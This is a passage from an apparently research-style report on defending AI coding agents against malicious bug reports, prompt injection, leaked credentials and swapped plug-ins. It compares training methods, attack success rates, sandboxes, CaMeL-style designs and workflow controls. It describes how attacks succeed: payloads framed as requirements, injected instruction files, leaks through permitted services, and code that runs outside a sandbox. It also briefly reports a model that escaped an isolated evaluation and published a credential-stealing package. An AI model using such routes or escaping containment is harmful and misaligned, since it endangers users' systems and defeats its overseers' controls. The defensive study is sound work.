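Le and colleagues designed FALCON for ordinary vulnerabilities and did not test it on malicious issues, but it might trigger a payload that a project's functional tests would not. Its attacking model reads the patch, so it may detect that a new function depends on a particular environment variable and write a probe that sets it. The rules also cover weaknesses of all five kinds in SWEADV.

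However, FALCON takes its definition of what the program should and shouldn't do from the task description, which the attacker wrote in these attacks. Its rule for broken cryptography applies when the task forbids an algorithm, but an attacker would write an issue that requests the weak one. A probe might also show that the program runs a command from a setting, but the issue would have presented this behavior as a requirement. To judge such a case correctly, FALCON would need security rules that the issue can't override. Running it on SWEADV would show how often this matters.

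### Do human reviewers catch malicious changes?

No one seems to have published data on how often human reviewers catch malicious changes in patches written by agents. The closest evidence comes from the two people who reviewed Przymus and colleagues' false bug reports. Their verdict was fairly optimistic, but unlike a maintainer going through a queue of patches, they knew they were assessing attacks.

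Studies of real pull requests mostly measure how much attention reviewers give to agents' work. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) reports an average of 3.6 human reviews per GitHub Copilot pull request, while pull requests from Devin and Codex typically got one or two quick reviews. Those from Claude Code waited longest for a first human review, with a median of 12.6 hours. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) reports that maintainers merge agents' security-related pull requests less often than agents' other pull requests and take longer to review them. This suggests that maintainers are more careful when a change is openly about security, but they might be less careful with an ordinary bug fix that contains a payload.

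Some evidence suggests that careful review still misses flaws. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) examined security patches written by agents. It found that reviewers often merged patches with recurring weaknesses, including injection flaws and path traversal, while rejecting others over minor issues. These flaws were accidental, so an attacker's payload could be easier or harder to notice.

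Even people looking for flaws can disagree about them. In the study by Bai and colleagues, two of the researchers independently assessed 35 patches and disagreed about whether five of them had a genuine weakness.

A useful experiment would mix malicious patches with ordinary ones and not tell reviewers which were which. *From Verdict to Diagnosis* (2026), a paper on security review of pull requests, describes a suitable kind of test case. It pairs some malicious pull requests with a harmless version that contains the complete fix. A reviewer who rejected everything would catch every attack but fail on all the harmless versions, so the test would measure whether reviewers can tell the two apart. Reviewers would also need access to the rest of the project, because a flaw may not be visible in the changed lines alone.

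## Training and prompting models to ignore injected instructions

Besides using separate detectors to check issues and patches, developers try to make the agent's own model less likely to act on an attacker's text. They can mark outside text in the prompt or train the model to ignore instructions in that text. Most current methods build on research published in 2024 and 2025.

### Marking outside text

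Spotlighting, which Hines and colleagues at Microsoft proposed in 2024, needs no training. The harness changes how outside text looks before the model reads it. The system prompt describes the change and tells the model not to follow instructions in any text that has it. There are three versions:

- Delimiting puts a marker at the start and end of the text.
- Datamarking puts a marker all through the text, for example by replacing every space with an unusual symbol.
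- Encoding rewrites the whole text in a scheme such as Base64, which turns it into a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. The model decodes it while reading.

An attacker who knows the closing delimiter can type it early, so the rest of the text appears to be outside the marked area. Datamarking leaves no single boundary to forge. Encoded text doesn't look like an instruction, but the model has to decode it without errors.

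Datamarking and encoding are awkward for coding agents because an agent often has to reproduce existing lines exactly to edit a file. In Python, the spaces at the start of a line are part of the program. The harness would have to undo the marking in every edit.

Microsoft combines spotlighting with hardened system prompts and a detector called Prompt Shields, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*. Spotlighting still depends on the model following the marks that identify untrusted text, and in Ye and colleagues' experiments, the wording of a passage influenced models more than its label did.

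### Ranking instructions by source

In *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to give some sources of instructions more authority than others. When instructions were compatible, they trained it to follow all of them. They made these examples by splitting a request, such as one for a short poem in Spanish, into parts and placing the parts at different levels of authority. When an instruction conflicted with one from a higher level, they trained the model to answer as if it had never seen the lower one. They treated every instruction in a web page or tool result as a conflict.

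OpenAI has since added an automated attacker, GPT-Red. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* explains that OpenAI trained it through self-play, in which models improve by competing with each other. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes how the company used GPT-Red's attacks to train Astra to resist malicious instructions and still complete legitimate tasks. In tests where a user tried to override a higher-ranked instruction, Astra resisted 99.99% of the time.

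That result is close to perfect, but the harness assigns each piece of text its rank. In the GitHub workflows that Isbarov and colleagues studied, the text of an issue reaches the model with a user's authority. An instruction file from an outsider's pull request gets the operator's higher authority, so a model that applied the ranking perfectly would follow the file's instructions.

### Training on injected examples

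StruQ and SecAlign, which Sizhe Chen, David Wagner and colleagues published in 2025, train a model to answer only the real task. StruQ has two parts:

1. A program in front of the model puts the developer's instruction and the outside text in separate fields. Reserved tokens mark the fields, and the program deletes any copies of those tokens from the outside text.
2. The researchers fine-tune the model on ordinary tasks. In some of them, they insert an instruction borrowed from another task into the outside text, but keep the answer to the original task as the correct one.

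SecAlign also shows the model what a wrong answer looks like. Each training example has a good answer, which does the real task, and a bad answer, which obeys the injected instruction. Let P be the probability that the model in training gives an answer, and P₀ the probability that it gave the same answer before training. Training increases

- log(P(good) / P₀(good)) − log(P(bad) / P₀(bad)).

Training can improve this score by making the good answer more likely or the bad one less likely. StruQ trains only on the good answer.

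Meta entered a 70-billion-parameter SecAlign model in the public competition described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*. The organisers kept up to nine successful attacks for each model in each scenario, which left 217 against the SecAlign model and 44 against Claude Opus 4.5, although the SecAlign model faced fewer scenarios. These attacks show that people can still mislead a model trained this way, but the competition didn't measure how much the training helped because it didn't include the same model without SecAlign training.

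### What developers report

The most recent Claude results are in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, which reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test. Anthropic ran its agent safety tests in Claude Code and computer-use settings without the extra safeguards it applies in production.

The best available rates for Opus 5 itself come from a benchmark by Gray Swan, the security company that runs the competition. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes an attack success rate of 0.2% for one attempt and 2.0% within 15. OpenAI tested Astra on a set of 1,810 attacks from Gray Swan's competitions. Both sets of results combine coding with other work, such as operating a computer through its screen.

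Attack success rates for coding alone are available for some earlier Claude models. VentureBeat reports that all 200 attack attempts on Opus 4.6 failed in a constrained coding environment. Anthropic lists this test under adaptive attackers. The digital agency Digital Applied (2026) gives coding figures from the system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

| Model and test | Attempts | Attacker | Safeguards | Attacks that succeeded |
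|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, coding | 200 | Adaptive | Off | 0% |
| Opus 4.8, coding | 200 per scenario | Adaptive | Unspecified | 2.09% |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, coding | 200 per scenario | Adaptive | Unspecified | 0.41% |
| Opus 5, Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | Fixed set of attacks | Unspecified | 2.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | Fixed set of attacks | On | 8.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's own indirect attacks | Average per attempt | GPT-Red | Unspecified | 0.21% |

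The two Gray Swan rows are not directly comparable. GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, scored 20.0% in the results that Schneier quotes and 27.0% in OpenAI's, so the attacks or the settings must have differed. Opus 5's rate was a tenth of Sol's in the same test, and Astra's was about a third. This suggests that Opus 5 is harder to mislead than Astra, but the comparison is rough.

Model rankings can also change from one test to another. In OpenAI's own indirect injection tests, attacks succeeded slightly less often on GPT-5.6 Terra (3.32%) and Luna (2.94%) than on GPT-5.6 Sol (3.77%). On Gray Swan's benchmark, Terra and Luna were less robust than Sol.

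Newer models aren't always more resistant. The blogger Zvi notes in *Claude Opus 4.8* that Opus 4.8 is somewhat worse at handling prompt injection than before. He suspects that Anthropic removed some of the relevant training because it encouraged dishonesty. The rise on the coding test from 0% for Opus 4.6 to 2.09% for Opus 4.8 fits that explanation, though Anthropic may also have made the test harder in between.

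### The public competition

Gray Swan's competition is a more independent test, although AI companies helped sponsor and design it. In the round published in March 2026, people attacked 2025 models, and 2.51% of attempts in the 15 coding scenarios succeeded. The success rates were 4.82% for agents that used other tools and 3.13% for agents that operated a computer.

The coding scenarios used copies of real open-source projects and transcripts from real coding sessions. Attackers could write in one place that an outsider might control, such as a code comment, a configuration file or a pull request description. They tried to make the agent run a particular command or change particular files, so the 2.51% figure combines command execution and code injection.

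Several features of the competition made attacks easier than they would be in practice. Participants saw the whole conversation before they wrote their text and knew which action they had to trigger. The organisers asked companies to turn off their filters, and most models ran without extended reasoning. On the other hand, an agent that carried out the harmful action but admitted it in its final message usually counted as having resisted, although the damage would have been the same.

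The organisers suggest that coding attacks failed more often because the transcripts resembled the models' safety training. If so, attacks might succeed more often in projects with unusual tools or conventions.

The 44 attacks that succeeded on Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, worked 44–81% of the time on the other models, while none of the attacks taken from an open Qwen model worked on Opus 4.5. A single participant wrote slightly different versions of one template that together succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models, so an attacker with a good template doesn't need to know which model a project uses.

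*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists further rounds through August 2026 and a three-week public bounty for attacks on the harnesses that companies deploy. The benchmark OpenAI used for Astra replays attacks from two of the 2026 rounds. Attacks adapted to a particular defence generally succeed more often than fixed ones, so a low attack success rate on a replayed set is weaker evidence of resistance than the same rate against people who are still adapting their attacks.

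### From one attempt to many

A low success rate for each attempt can still mean that a persistent attacker will probably succeed. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

- 1 − (1 − p)^k.

The term (1 − p)^k is the chance that every attempt fails. With p = 1% and k = 100, it is about 37%, so the attacker has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

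The formula shows why the number of attempts matters in a system card. Digital Applied's figure of 0.41% for Fable 5 could be the success rate per attempt or the share of scenarios in which an attack succeeded within 200 attempts. If it is the rate per attempt, the formula gives a 56% chance of at least one success in 200 attempts.

The formula makes a strong assumption of independence, and measured rates are usually lower than it predicts. The table includes two sets of figures that don't come from coding tasks: those for Opus 4.5 from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and VentureBeat's for Opus 4.6 operating a computer without safeguards.

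| Model | One attempt | Number of attempts | Formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6, computer use | 17.8% | 200 | almost 100% | 78.6% |

Rounding explains part of the gap in the first two rows. The larger gaps probably arise because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. Suppose a model faces ten scenarios, and attacks work half the time in one of them and never in the other nine. The average success rate for one attempt is 5%, so the formula predicts 54% after 15 attempts. The true average is 10%, because more attempts help the attacker only in the vulnerable scenario.

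The competition shows the same effect. Participants made about 12,000 attempts on Opus 4.5 and succeeded 0.5% of the time. If the attempts were spread evenly over the 37 scenarios, each would get about 324, and the formula would predict at least one success in 80% of the scenarios. Participants succeeded in 13 scenarios, or 35%. A project owner needs to know whether their setup resembles one of those 13, and the average rate doesn't show that.

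In the competition, the share of successful attempts against each model stayed roughly constant over time, although attackers who learn from their failures could succeed more often than the formula predicts. When the organisers reran successful attacks on the same model, those on the Claude and GPT models worked again at least half the time, but not always, so an attacker whose text fails once may only need to submit it again.

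An attacker could also send one report to each of many projects. If each report had a 0.2% chance of success and the results were independent, 1,000 reports would give an 86% chance of at least one success. Projects that use the same model would tend to resist or fail together, so the real chance could be quite different.

### When the issue is the task

An agent that fixes bugs can't ignore every instruction in an issue, because the issue is both untrusted text and the task. A summariser doesn't have this problem, since it can summarise a web page without following any of the instructions in it.

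A developer could try to separate the user's instruction from the text of the issue. The instruction would be "resolve the issue below", and the issue would go in the field for outside text. The model could then use the report as information about the bug without obeying it. This would stop the agent from following a line that told it to upload a password file, because resolving a bug doesn't require that.

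It would do much less against the malicious astropy report, because a false error trace and an extra requirement don't have to be phrased as orders, and genuine reports also contain traces and requirements. StruQ's training helps little here, because the instructions it inserts come from unrelated tasks.

The published tests also use attacks that are easier to resist than a malicious bug report. OpenAI describes an indirect attack as one that tries to redirect an agent beyond the user's request, but a payload presented as part of the repair appears to fall within that request. In Gray Swan's competition, the harmful action was related to the agent's work but always clearly against the user's interest. The organisers left testing different degrees of similarity between the action and the work to future research. The low attack success rates for new models are therefore good evidence that they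 resist planted commands, but much weaker evidence that they resist malicious bug reports.

When the attacker supplies the task, a model's willingness to refuse harmful work may matter as much as its resistance to injection. The two don't always improve together. Anthropic found that Opus 5.5 matched or beat Opus 5 on prompt injection but refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. Those requests came directly from users, and a malicious bug report tends to look more innocent, so the refusal rates may not apply to it.

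### Can the model judge what serves the goal?

One reply is that a model could make only the changes that serve an issue's stated goal, instead of obeying or ignoring the whole issue. In the astropy case, it would correct the calculation and leave out the shell command, as a maintainer probably would.

Newer models may be fairly good at recognizing requests that don't fit an issue's goal. A coding agent has also read the surrounding code, so it knows more than a judge that sees only the issue. But the attacker writes the goal as well as the request. If the issue asks for support for outside preprocessing tools, a function that runs an outside program serves that goal. Weak hashing raises a different problem, because the outdated method does produce the value the issue asks for. The model would have to consider whether each change is safe as well as relevant, but the LLM judges in SWEADV often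 accepted harmful code that came with a plausible reason.

A developer can make the judgement easier by setting limits in the system prompt, which the attacker doesn't write. For example, the developer could forbid bug fixes from adding shell commands, new network connections or weaker cryptography, even if an issue includes a request for them. Such a request would then conflict with a higher-ranked instruction, and models now handle that kind of conflict well. The defensive prompts in the IMBIA study used a similar approach, though their rules closely matched the attacks. Some legitimate fixes would also break these limits, so the agent would need a way to stop and ask a person.

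Training could also target the problem directly by applying SecAlign's method to pairs of patches for the same malicious issue, a good one that makes only the repair and a bad one that includes the payload. The training set would also need legitimate issues with unusual requirements, where the good patch meets all of them. Otherwise, the model might learn to leave out anything unfamiliar, which would lower its fix rate.

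## Limiting what a misled agent can change or release

Some attacks will get past both detectors and training, so a project also has to limit what an agent can reach once an attacker has misled it. The usual controls work well against malicious commands and stolen credentials, but much less well against malicious code in a patch, because the agent has to be allowed to submit patches to do its job.

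### Containing commands and credentials

A sandbox is an isolated environment that restricts which files, programs and servers a process can use. If an agent runs a malicious command there, the damage should stay inside. But a sandbox protects only against what runs in it, and some of an agent's tools may run outside it. Red Hat (2026) warns that every part of a Claude Code plug-in runs outside a sandbox, with all of the user's permissions.

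Ordinary commands can also do more than their names suggest. For example, the Linux `find` command can run a program on each file it finds. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) recommends giving the agent a replacement that can only search.

A network allowlist names the servers that the agent may contact and blocks the rest. This makes it harder to send out stolen data, but an attacker can still send it through a permitted service. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) gives the example of a system that allows email, where an injected instruction can put the secret in a plausible message. For an agent that reviews code, the permitted service is GitHub. In the GitInject tests, sandbox and network rules blocked attempts to read a token directly or send data to an outside server. But a review agent has to be able to post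 comments, so other attacks still worked by getting the agent to post the credential in a public comment.

It is safer to keep credentials away from the agent altogether. If a job needs one, the credential should expire quickly and allow as little as possible. GitHub's own job token expires when the job ends, whereas the publishing token in the Cline incident still worked eight days after the flaw became public. A short lifetime won't stop an attacker who uses a token immediately, but limited permissions may, since a token that can only read the code can't be used to change it.

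Restricting a job's permissions doesn't help much if it can pass files to one with more permissions, as Cline's triage job could through a shared cache. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、Google、OpenAIのコーディングエージェントに重大な脆弱性 認証情報窃取などの恐れ* (2026) relays advice to separate the stages of a workflow, give them no shared writable folder, and treat files from one stage as untrusted in the next.

A project should also test that its isolation works. *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) recounts a failure that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026. During a supposedly isolated security evaluation, Claude Mythos 5 reached the real internet and published a Python package containing code that stole credentials. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. No outside attacker had requested it, and the model continued on the false premise that it was still in a simulation.

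### Why injected code gets out of the sandbox

In NVIDIA's demonstration, Codex worked in an isolated environment without internet access, and the unwanted delay still ended up in the pull request. The sandbox worked as designed, but it could not distinguish the requested change from the injected one because both were edits to a file the agent was allowed to change.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe how an attacker could use the code an agent writes to get around limits on the agent itself. If the agent can't contact a malicious server, it can write code that will contact the server later. If it can't install a malicious package, it can add a line that imports the package and leave the developer to install it when the program fails to start. The code then runs on a developer's or customer's machine, where none of the agent's restrictions apply.

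Sandboxes are still worth using for coding agents, particularly when the agents run tests on code they have just changed. But a sandbox only delays the harm from a malicious patch until someone merges the patch and runs the software.

### Separating reading from acting

Another approach is to build the agent so that the part that reads untrusted text can't choose what happens next. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues propose six patterns for doing this. In all six, once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any harmful action. Each pattern gives up some flexibility, because the researchers think general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees with current models.

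| Pattern | How it works | What an injection can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Influence the choice, if it is in the request itself |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads outside data | Change the content passed to those calls |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Make the answer about that document wrong |
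| Dual LLM | One model plans and calls tools, and another reads untrusted text without tools | Change values that the planner uses but can't see |
| Code then execute | The model writes a whole program in advance, which can call tools and other models | Change the data that the program processes |
| Context minimisation | The system removes the user's prompt before later steps | Influence the steps before its removal |

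In the "plan then execute" pattern, an assistant plans its calls before it runs them. For example, if a user asks it to send today's schedule to their boss, it plans one call to read the calendar and another to email the boss. A malicious calendar entry can't add a third call or change the recipient, but it can change the text of the email. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025) adds that a system can check the whole plan against security rules before running any of it.

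CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), is the best-known design of the "code then execute" kind. It has three main parts:

| Part | What it reads | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Privileged model | The user's request, but no untrusted data | Write the program, in a restricted form of Python |
| Quarantined model | Untrusted text that the program passes to it | Return a value, without calling any tools |
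| Interpreter (ordinary software) | The program and all its values | Run the program and check each tool call against a policy |

The interpreter also tags each value with where it came from and who may see it. A policy might then forbid sending text from a private document to an outside address. A fixed plan alone doesn't prevent leaks. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) describes an injection that makes the quarantined model copy private notes into a reply, which the plan then sends as usual. A monitor can use the tags to stop this.

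Tags don't catch every leak either. In another example from the same paper, the program takes one of two paths depending on the quarantined model's answer. An injected answer can make that choice depend on a private value, so the path reveals the value even though the program never sends it. To catch this, the tags would have to track the program's decisions as well as its data.

Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents use imitation tools for tasks like handling email and making bank payments. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with its guarantee in place, compared with 84% for an undefended system. The gap would probably be larger for software repair, where an agent often can't know what to do next until it has read the code and seen a test fail.

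### Does the guarantee cover the code?

For a coding agent, the guarantee covers the tool calls but not the content of the code. Suppose a CaMeL-style agent receives the request "fix the bug in this issue" and treats the issue itself as untrusted. Its program might be:

1. Read the issue.
2. Ask the quarantined model which function to change.
3. Ask the quarantined model to rewrite that function.
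4. Save the new version.
5. Run the tests.
6. Open a pull request.

An instruction in the issue to upload a password file would fail because the program has no upload step. The malicious astropy report from Trad and colleagues' study would probably still work. The quarantined model would read the false requirement in step 3 and could add the function that runs an attacker's command. All six calls would then run as planned, and the pull request would contain the payload.

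Step 5 weakens even the guarantee about actions, because it runs code that the quarantined model has just written. That code can do anything the test environment allows. An attacker who can't add a tool call might get the same result by putting the command in the function, so this design still needs a sandbox.

Tags don't fully solve the problem either. The new function would carry a tag showing that it came partly from a stranger's issue, but so would every legitimate fix for a bug that a stranger reported. A policy that blocked all tagged code would block the agent's whole output. The tags could be more useful to a reviewer, by showing which changes depended on outside text.

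The protection is weaker still if the harness passes the issue to the planning model as the user's request, as many GitHub workflows do. An attacker who wrote the issue could then influence the program the model writes. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues state that planning in advance doesn't stop injections in the user's prompt.

The safest design for software agents considered in "Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections" gives the main model outside documentation and code only in a strict format. A quarantined model converts the material into a formal description of the available functions, with limits such as 30 characters for a method name. An injection is unlikely to survive that conversion, but the main model also loses the explanations and examples that help developers use an unfamiliar library.

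A project could similarly reduce each issue to a failing input and the expected result. An attacker then couldn't add a requirement about preprocessing, but could still give a false expected result. Many real bugs don't fit this format, and feature requests rarely would. The design-patterns paper describes these losses but doesn't measure them.

### Pinned code and Plugin4Shell

Besides an agent's patch, a project takes in code from packages and plug-ins. These can change after someone has reviewed them, so developers pin them to a particular version. For code stored in Git, the strongest pin is the commit hash, a long identifier calculated from the content and history of one saved version. According to Red Hat, updates to Claude Code plug-ins had neither a version pin nor a content hash, so anyone who reinstalled a plug-in got whatever was then on the repository's default branch.

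Some marketplaces pin plug-ins to a reviewed commit. In September 2026, AIR, a security company that specialises in add-ons for agents, showed in *Plugin4Shell* that four major agents (Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI) requested the pinned commit but never checked that they had received it. Someone who controlled the plug-in's repository could make the request return different code, and the agent would install that code as if it had passed review.

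The flaw needed no action from the user. Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* (2026) explains that Claude Code and Codex update plug-ins in the background by default. When a marketplace moved its pin to a new version, the swapped code could reach people who had already installed the plug-in, and it would run on their machines with the same access as the agent.

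AIR found the flaw in May and told the vendors in June. Anthropic fixed it in Claude Code 2.1.179 and OpenAI in Codex 0.146.0. Microsoft had not released a fix for Copilot when the report appeared, and Google discontinued Gemini CLI instead of fixing it. According to IlSoftware.it's *Plugin4Shell, falla zero-click negli agenti AI*, GitHub said its platform doesn't allow the misleading names the attack on Copilot needs. The researchers replied that Copilot also accepts repositories hosted elsewhere.

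AIR sells a plug-in marketplace and a filter, and its report advertises that users of these products were not affected. AIR also calls the whole attack chain proven, although it demonstrated the takeover of other people's add-ons and the failure of the pins in separate studies. But the researchers had working demonstrations against all four agents, and two vendors changed their products in response. The agents had skipped a simple comparison between the commit they received and the commit on record. Even a careful marketplace could not make that comparison for them, because each agent fetches the code itself.

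Even an enforced pin guarantees only that the code is what someone approved, so it doesn't help with a package the project has never used. Trent describes an intrusion that Mandiant, a security company, reported in September 2026. An attacker hijacked a developer's session with a coding assistant, which then recommended a malicious package, and a worm later spread through roughly 100 of the victim company's internal repositories. Trent suggests making agents install packages through an internal server or from an approved list, which could have blocked a new package.

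### Files that a task shouldn't change

If an agent can edit its own instruction file, such as AGENTS.md, one successful injection can have lasting effects. NVIDIA recommends restricting access to AGENTS.md and monitoring it for unexpected changes. Such restrictions can fail, however. One of the flaws presented at the Black Hat conference in August was in the rule that Codex used to decide which files to make read-only. According to Mynavi News, the flaw let an attacker rewrite AGENTS.md and control everything the agent did afterwards. OpenAI fixed it before the researchers published their findings.

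Other settings need the same protection. Trent reports that the Shai-Hulud malware family has added commands to Claude Code's settings so that they run whenever a session starts. Removing the package that delivered the malware doesn't necessarily remove these commands.

When an agent reviews a stranger's pull request, the workflow can ignore any instruction files in the proposed version and use those already on the main branch. Isbarov and colleagues tested a simple variant that deleted all Markdown files before the agent started. This stopped every attack delivered through such a file. They warn that the list of files to exclude keeps growing. Gemini CLI also loads commands from another type of file, and claude-code-action supports custom tools written in Python and TypeScript. They didn't test whether an attacker could use these.

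A project could apply the same idea to ordinary repairs by having a check outside the model reject any bug fix that changes workflow files, the dependency list or the agent's settings, unless a maintainer has allowed it. This would stop an agent from quietly giving itself more access. It would not have stopped the attacks in SWEADV, because those issues contained requests to connect the payload to the function that the real fix changes most. Any rule that let the agent repair the bug would also have let it edit that function.

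### The defences GitInject tested

Isbarov and colleagues tested several controls on live workflows, using nine attacks delivered through pull requests and five harmless review tasks. They ran each attack and task five times under every configuration.

| Defence | Harmless tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 of 5 | 9 of 9 |
| Don't store the job's token with the downloaded code | 5 of 5 | 6 of 9 |
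| Restrict the agent's tools | 4 of 5 | 5 of 9 |
| Delete Markdown files before the review | 4 of 5 | 3 of 9 |
| Accept pull requests only from trusted authors | 4 of 5 | 0 of 9 |
| Let the agent advise but not merge | 4 of 5 | 9 of 9 |
| Token, tool and Markdown measures together | 4 of 5 | 2 of 9 |
| All three, plus the author restriction | 3 of 5 | 0 of 9 |

The first defence changes one setting in GitHub's standard download step, and the researchers recommend it for every repository because it had no drawbacks in their tests. It can't protect a credential stored elsewhere. Google's agent kept its model key in a separate process, and one attack still recovered it.

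Restricting tools stopped all the credential thefts but none of the four attacks on the reviewer's judgement. In those four attacks, the agent overlooks a flaw in the submitted code, which requires no forbidden command. These attacks matter most for code injection because a misled reviewer can help a malicious patch get accepted. Deleting Markdown files stopped the three that relied on an instruction file but not the fourth, which was in the text of the pull request.

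Only the author restriction stopped all nine attacks. It denies the service to anyone who is not on the trusted list, and every attack came from someone not on it, so the choice of attacks guaranteed the perfect score. The restriction would not protect against a malicious instruction file that a maintainer had already merged.

Preventing the agent from merging code is more useful than its test result implies, because a person must then make the final decision. In the test, all nine attacks still succeeded by their original definitions, such as getting the agent to leak a token or miss a flaw.

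The test included only five harmless tasks, so it gives at best a rough idea of how much legitimate work is lost. The agents were reviewing code, and the one task lost to the tool restriction needed a shell. An agent that writes code needs a shell far more often, to run tests and reproduce bugs, so the same restriction would probably block much more of its work. None of the nine attacks tested whether an agent would write a payload into its own patch.

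### What vendors ship and recommend

Many projects copy a vendor's example workflow, so its default settings are in effect the vendor's advice. Isbarov and colleagues list the settings of the examples they tested. The table shows whether each example left GitHub's token in the downloaded repository and what the agent could run.

| Workflow | Token left with the code | What the agent could run |
|---|---|---|
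| Claude, pull request review | Yes | Commands to view and comment on pull requests |
| Claude, issue triage | Yes | Anything |
| Codex, pull request review | Yes | Whatever Codex's default sandbox allows |
| Gemini assistant | No | Five commands for printing and searching text |
| Cline assistant | Yes | Anything |

Google's example was the strictest of the five, yet attacks through an instruction file got credentials from all three Gemini models. Read-only commands are still dangerous if they can access secrets.

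The vendors' written guidance is stricter than some of these examples. Anthropic warns about the setting that lets anyone start its agent, although its triage example used that setting. Google attaches a security warning to the trigger that gives outsiders' pull requests access to secrets. GitHub lets a project require a maintainer's approval before a workflow runs on an outsider's contribution. OpenAI's example relies mainly on the Codex sandbox, which can limit what commands do but doesn't check the patch. The vendors may have changed their defaults since these tests.

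eSecurity Planet's *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents* makes a related point about the Black Hat findings. The vendors shipped defaults similar to their own vulnerable workflows, so users could have inherited the same weaknesses. A project that adopts an example should check its triggers, token and tools before turning it on.

### Approval before merge and release

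A maintainer can approve an agent's work at several points, and each approval protects against different things. If the maintainer refuses to let a workflow start, no attack on the agent can succeed. Isbarov and colleagues point out that once the maintainer allows it, the agent is as exposed as it would be without the approval step.

Human approval before merging comes too late to protect credentials, but it is the main control left against malicious code in a patch, and it works only if the reviewer notices the payload. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people approve unsafe actions, and that asking for confirmation too often defeats the purpose of automation. A project could reserve careful review for patches that began with a stranger's issue or that add shell commands, network access or new dependencies. The detectors that Trad and colleagues tested might help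 choose those patches, but they missed too many attacks to replace the review.

An agent may also be able to affect a release without a merge. Isbarov and colleagues attacked a workflow in which Claude repairs failing builds. The attacker added a test whose error message contained false deployment steps. In all five runs from the repository owner's account, Claude wrote a function with a security flaw and moved the label for version 1.0.0 to the new, unreviewed code. Anyone who downloaded the software by that label would have received the flawed version.

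The same attack failed from an outsider's account because the workflow never started. Its starting condition requires a piece of information that GitHub leaves out for outside contributions. The researchers dropped the case from their results because only someone with write access could carry out the attack. Since a platform quirk stopped the outsider, rather than any restriction on the agent, denying the repair job permission to move release labels would be a more dependable control. Projects that use the software can protect themselves by pinning a commit hash instead of a label, provided their tools check the hash.

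Requiring approval before release works only if nobody can publish without it. At Cline, someone used a stolen token to do just that. To prevent this, the package registry would have to accept releases only from the approved job, ideally with a credential valid only for that release.

The table compares these controls. GitInject measured a few of the entries, and the rest are judgements based on how each control works. The last column assumes that the payload arrives in an ordinary bug report.

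| Control | Command run on the machine | Stolen credential | Malicious code in the patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Contains most of the damage | Helps if secrets stay outside it | No protection |
| Network allowlist | Blocks contact with unapproved servers | Helps, but secrets can leave through permitted services | No protection |
| Short-lived credentials with few permissions | Little effect | Limits what a thief can do and for how long | Can stop the agent from merging its own patch |
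| Restricted tools | Blocks the excluded commands | Stopped the thefts tested in GitInject | No protection |
| CaMeL and similar designs | Untrusted text can't add tool calls, but generated code can still run | Policies can block many leaks | Doesn't check what the code does |
| Enforced pins | Stop swapped packages and plug-ins | Stop theft by swapped code | No protection against code the agent writes |
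| Protected instruction files | Remove one source of false orders | Remove one source of false orders | Little effect, because the bug report is enough |
| Limits on which files a task may change | Protect workflows and settings from later misuse | Some indirect protection | Miss a payload in a file the repair needs |
| Only trusted people can start the agent | Blocks strangers' direct attacks | Blocks strangers' direct attacks | Works until a trusted person passes on the bad report |
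| Human approval before merge | Too late | Too late | Works if the reviewer notices the payload |
| Human approval before release | Too late | Can stop a thief from publishing, if the registry enforces it | Gives a second chance to notice the payload |
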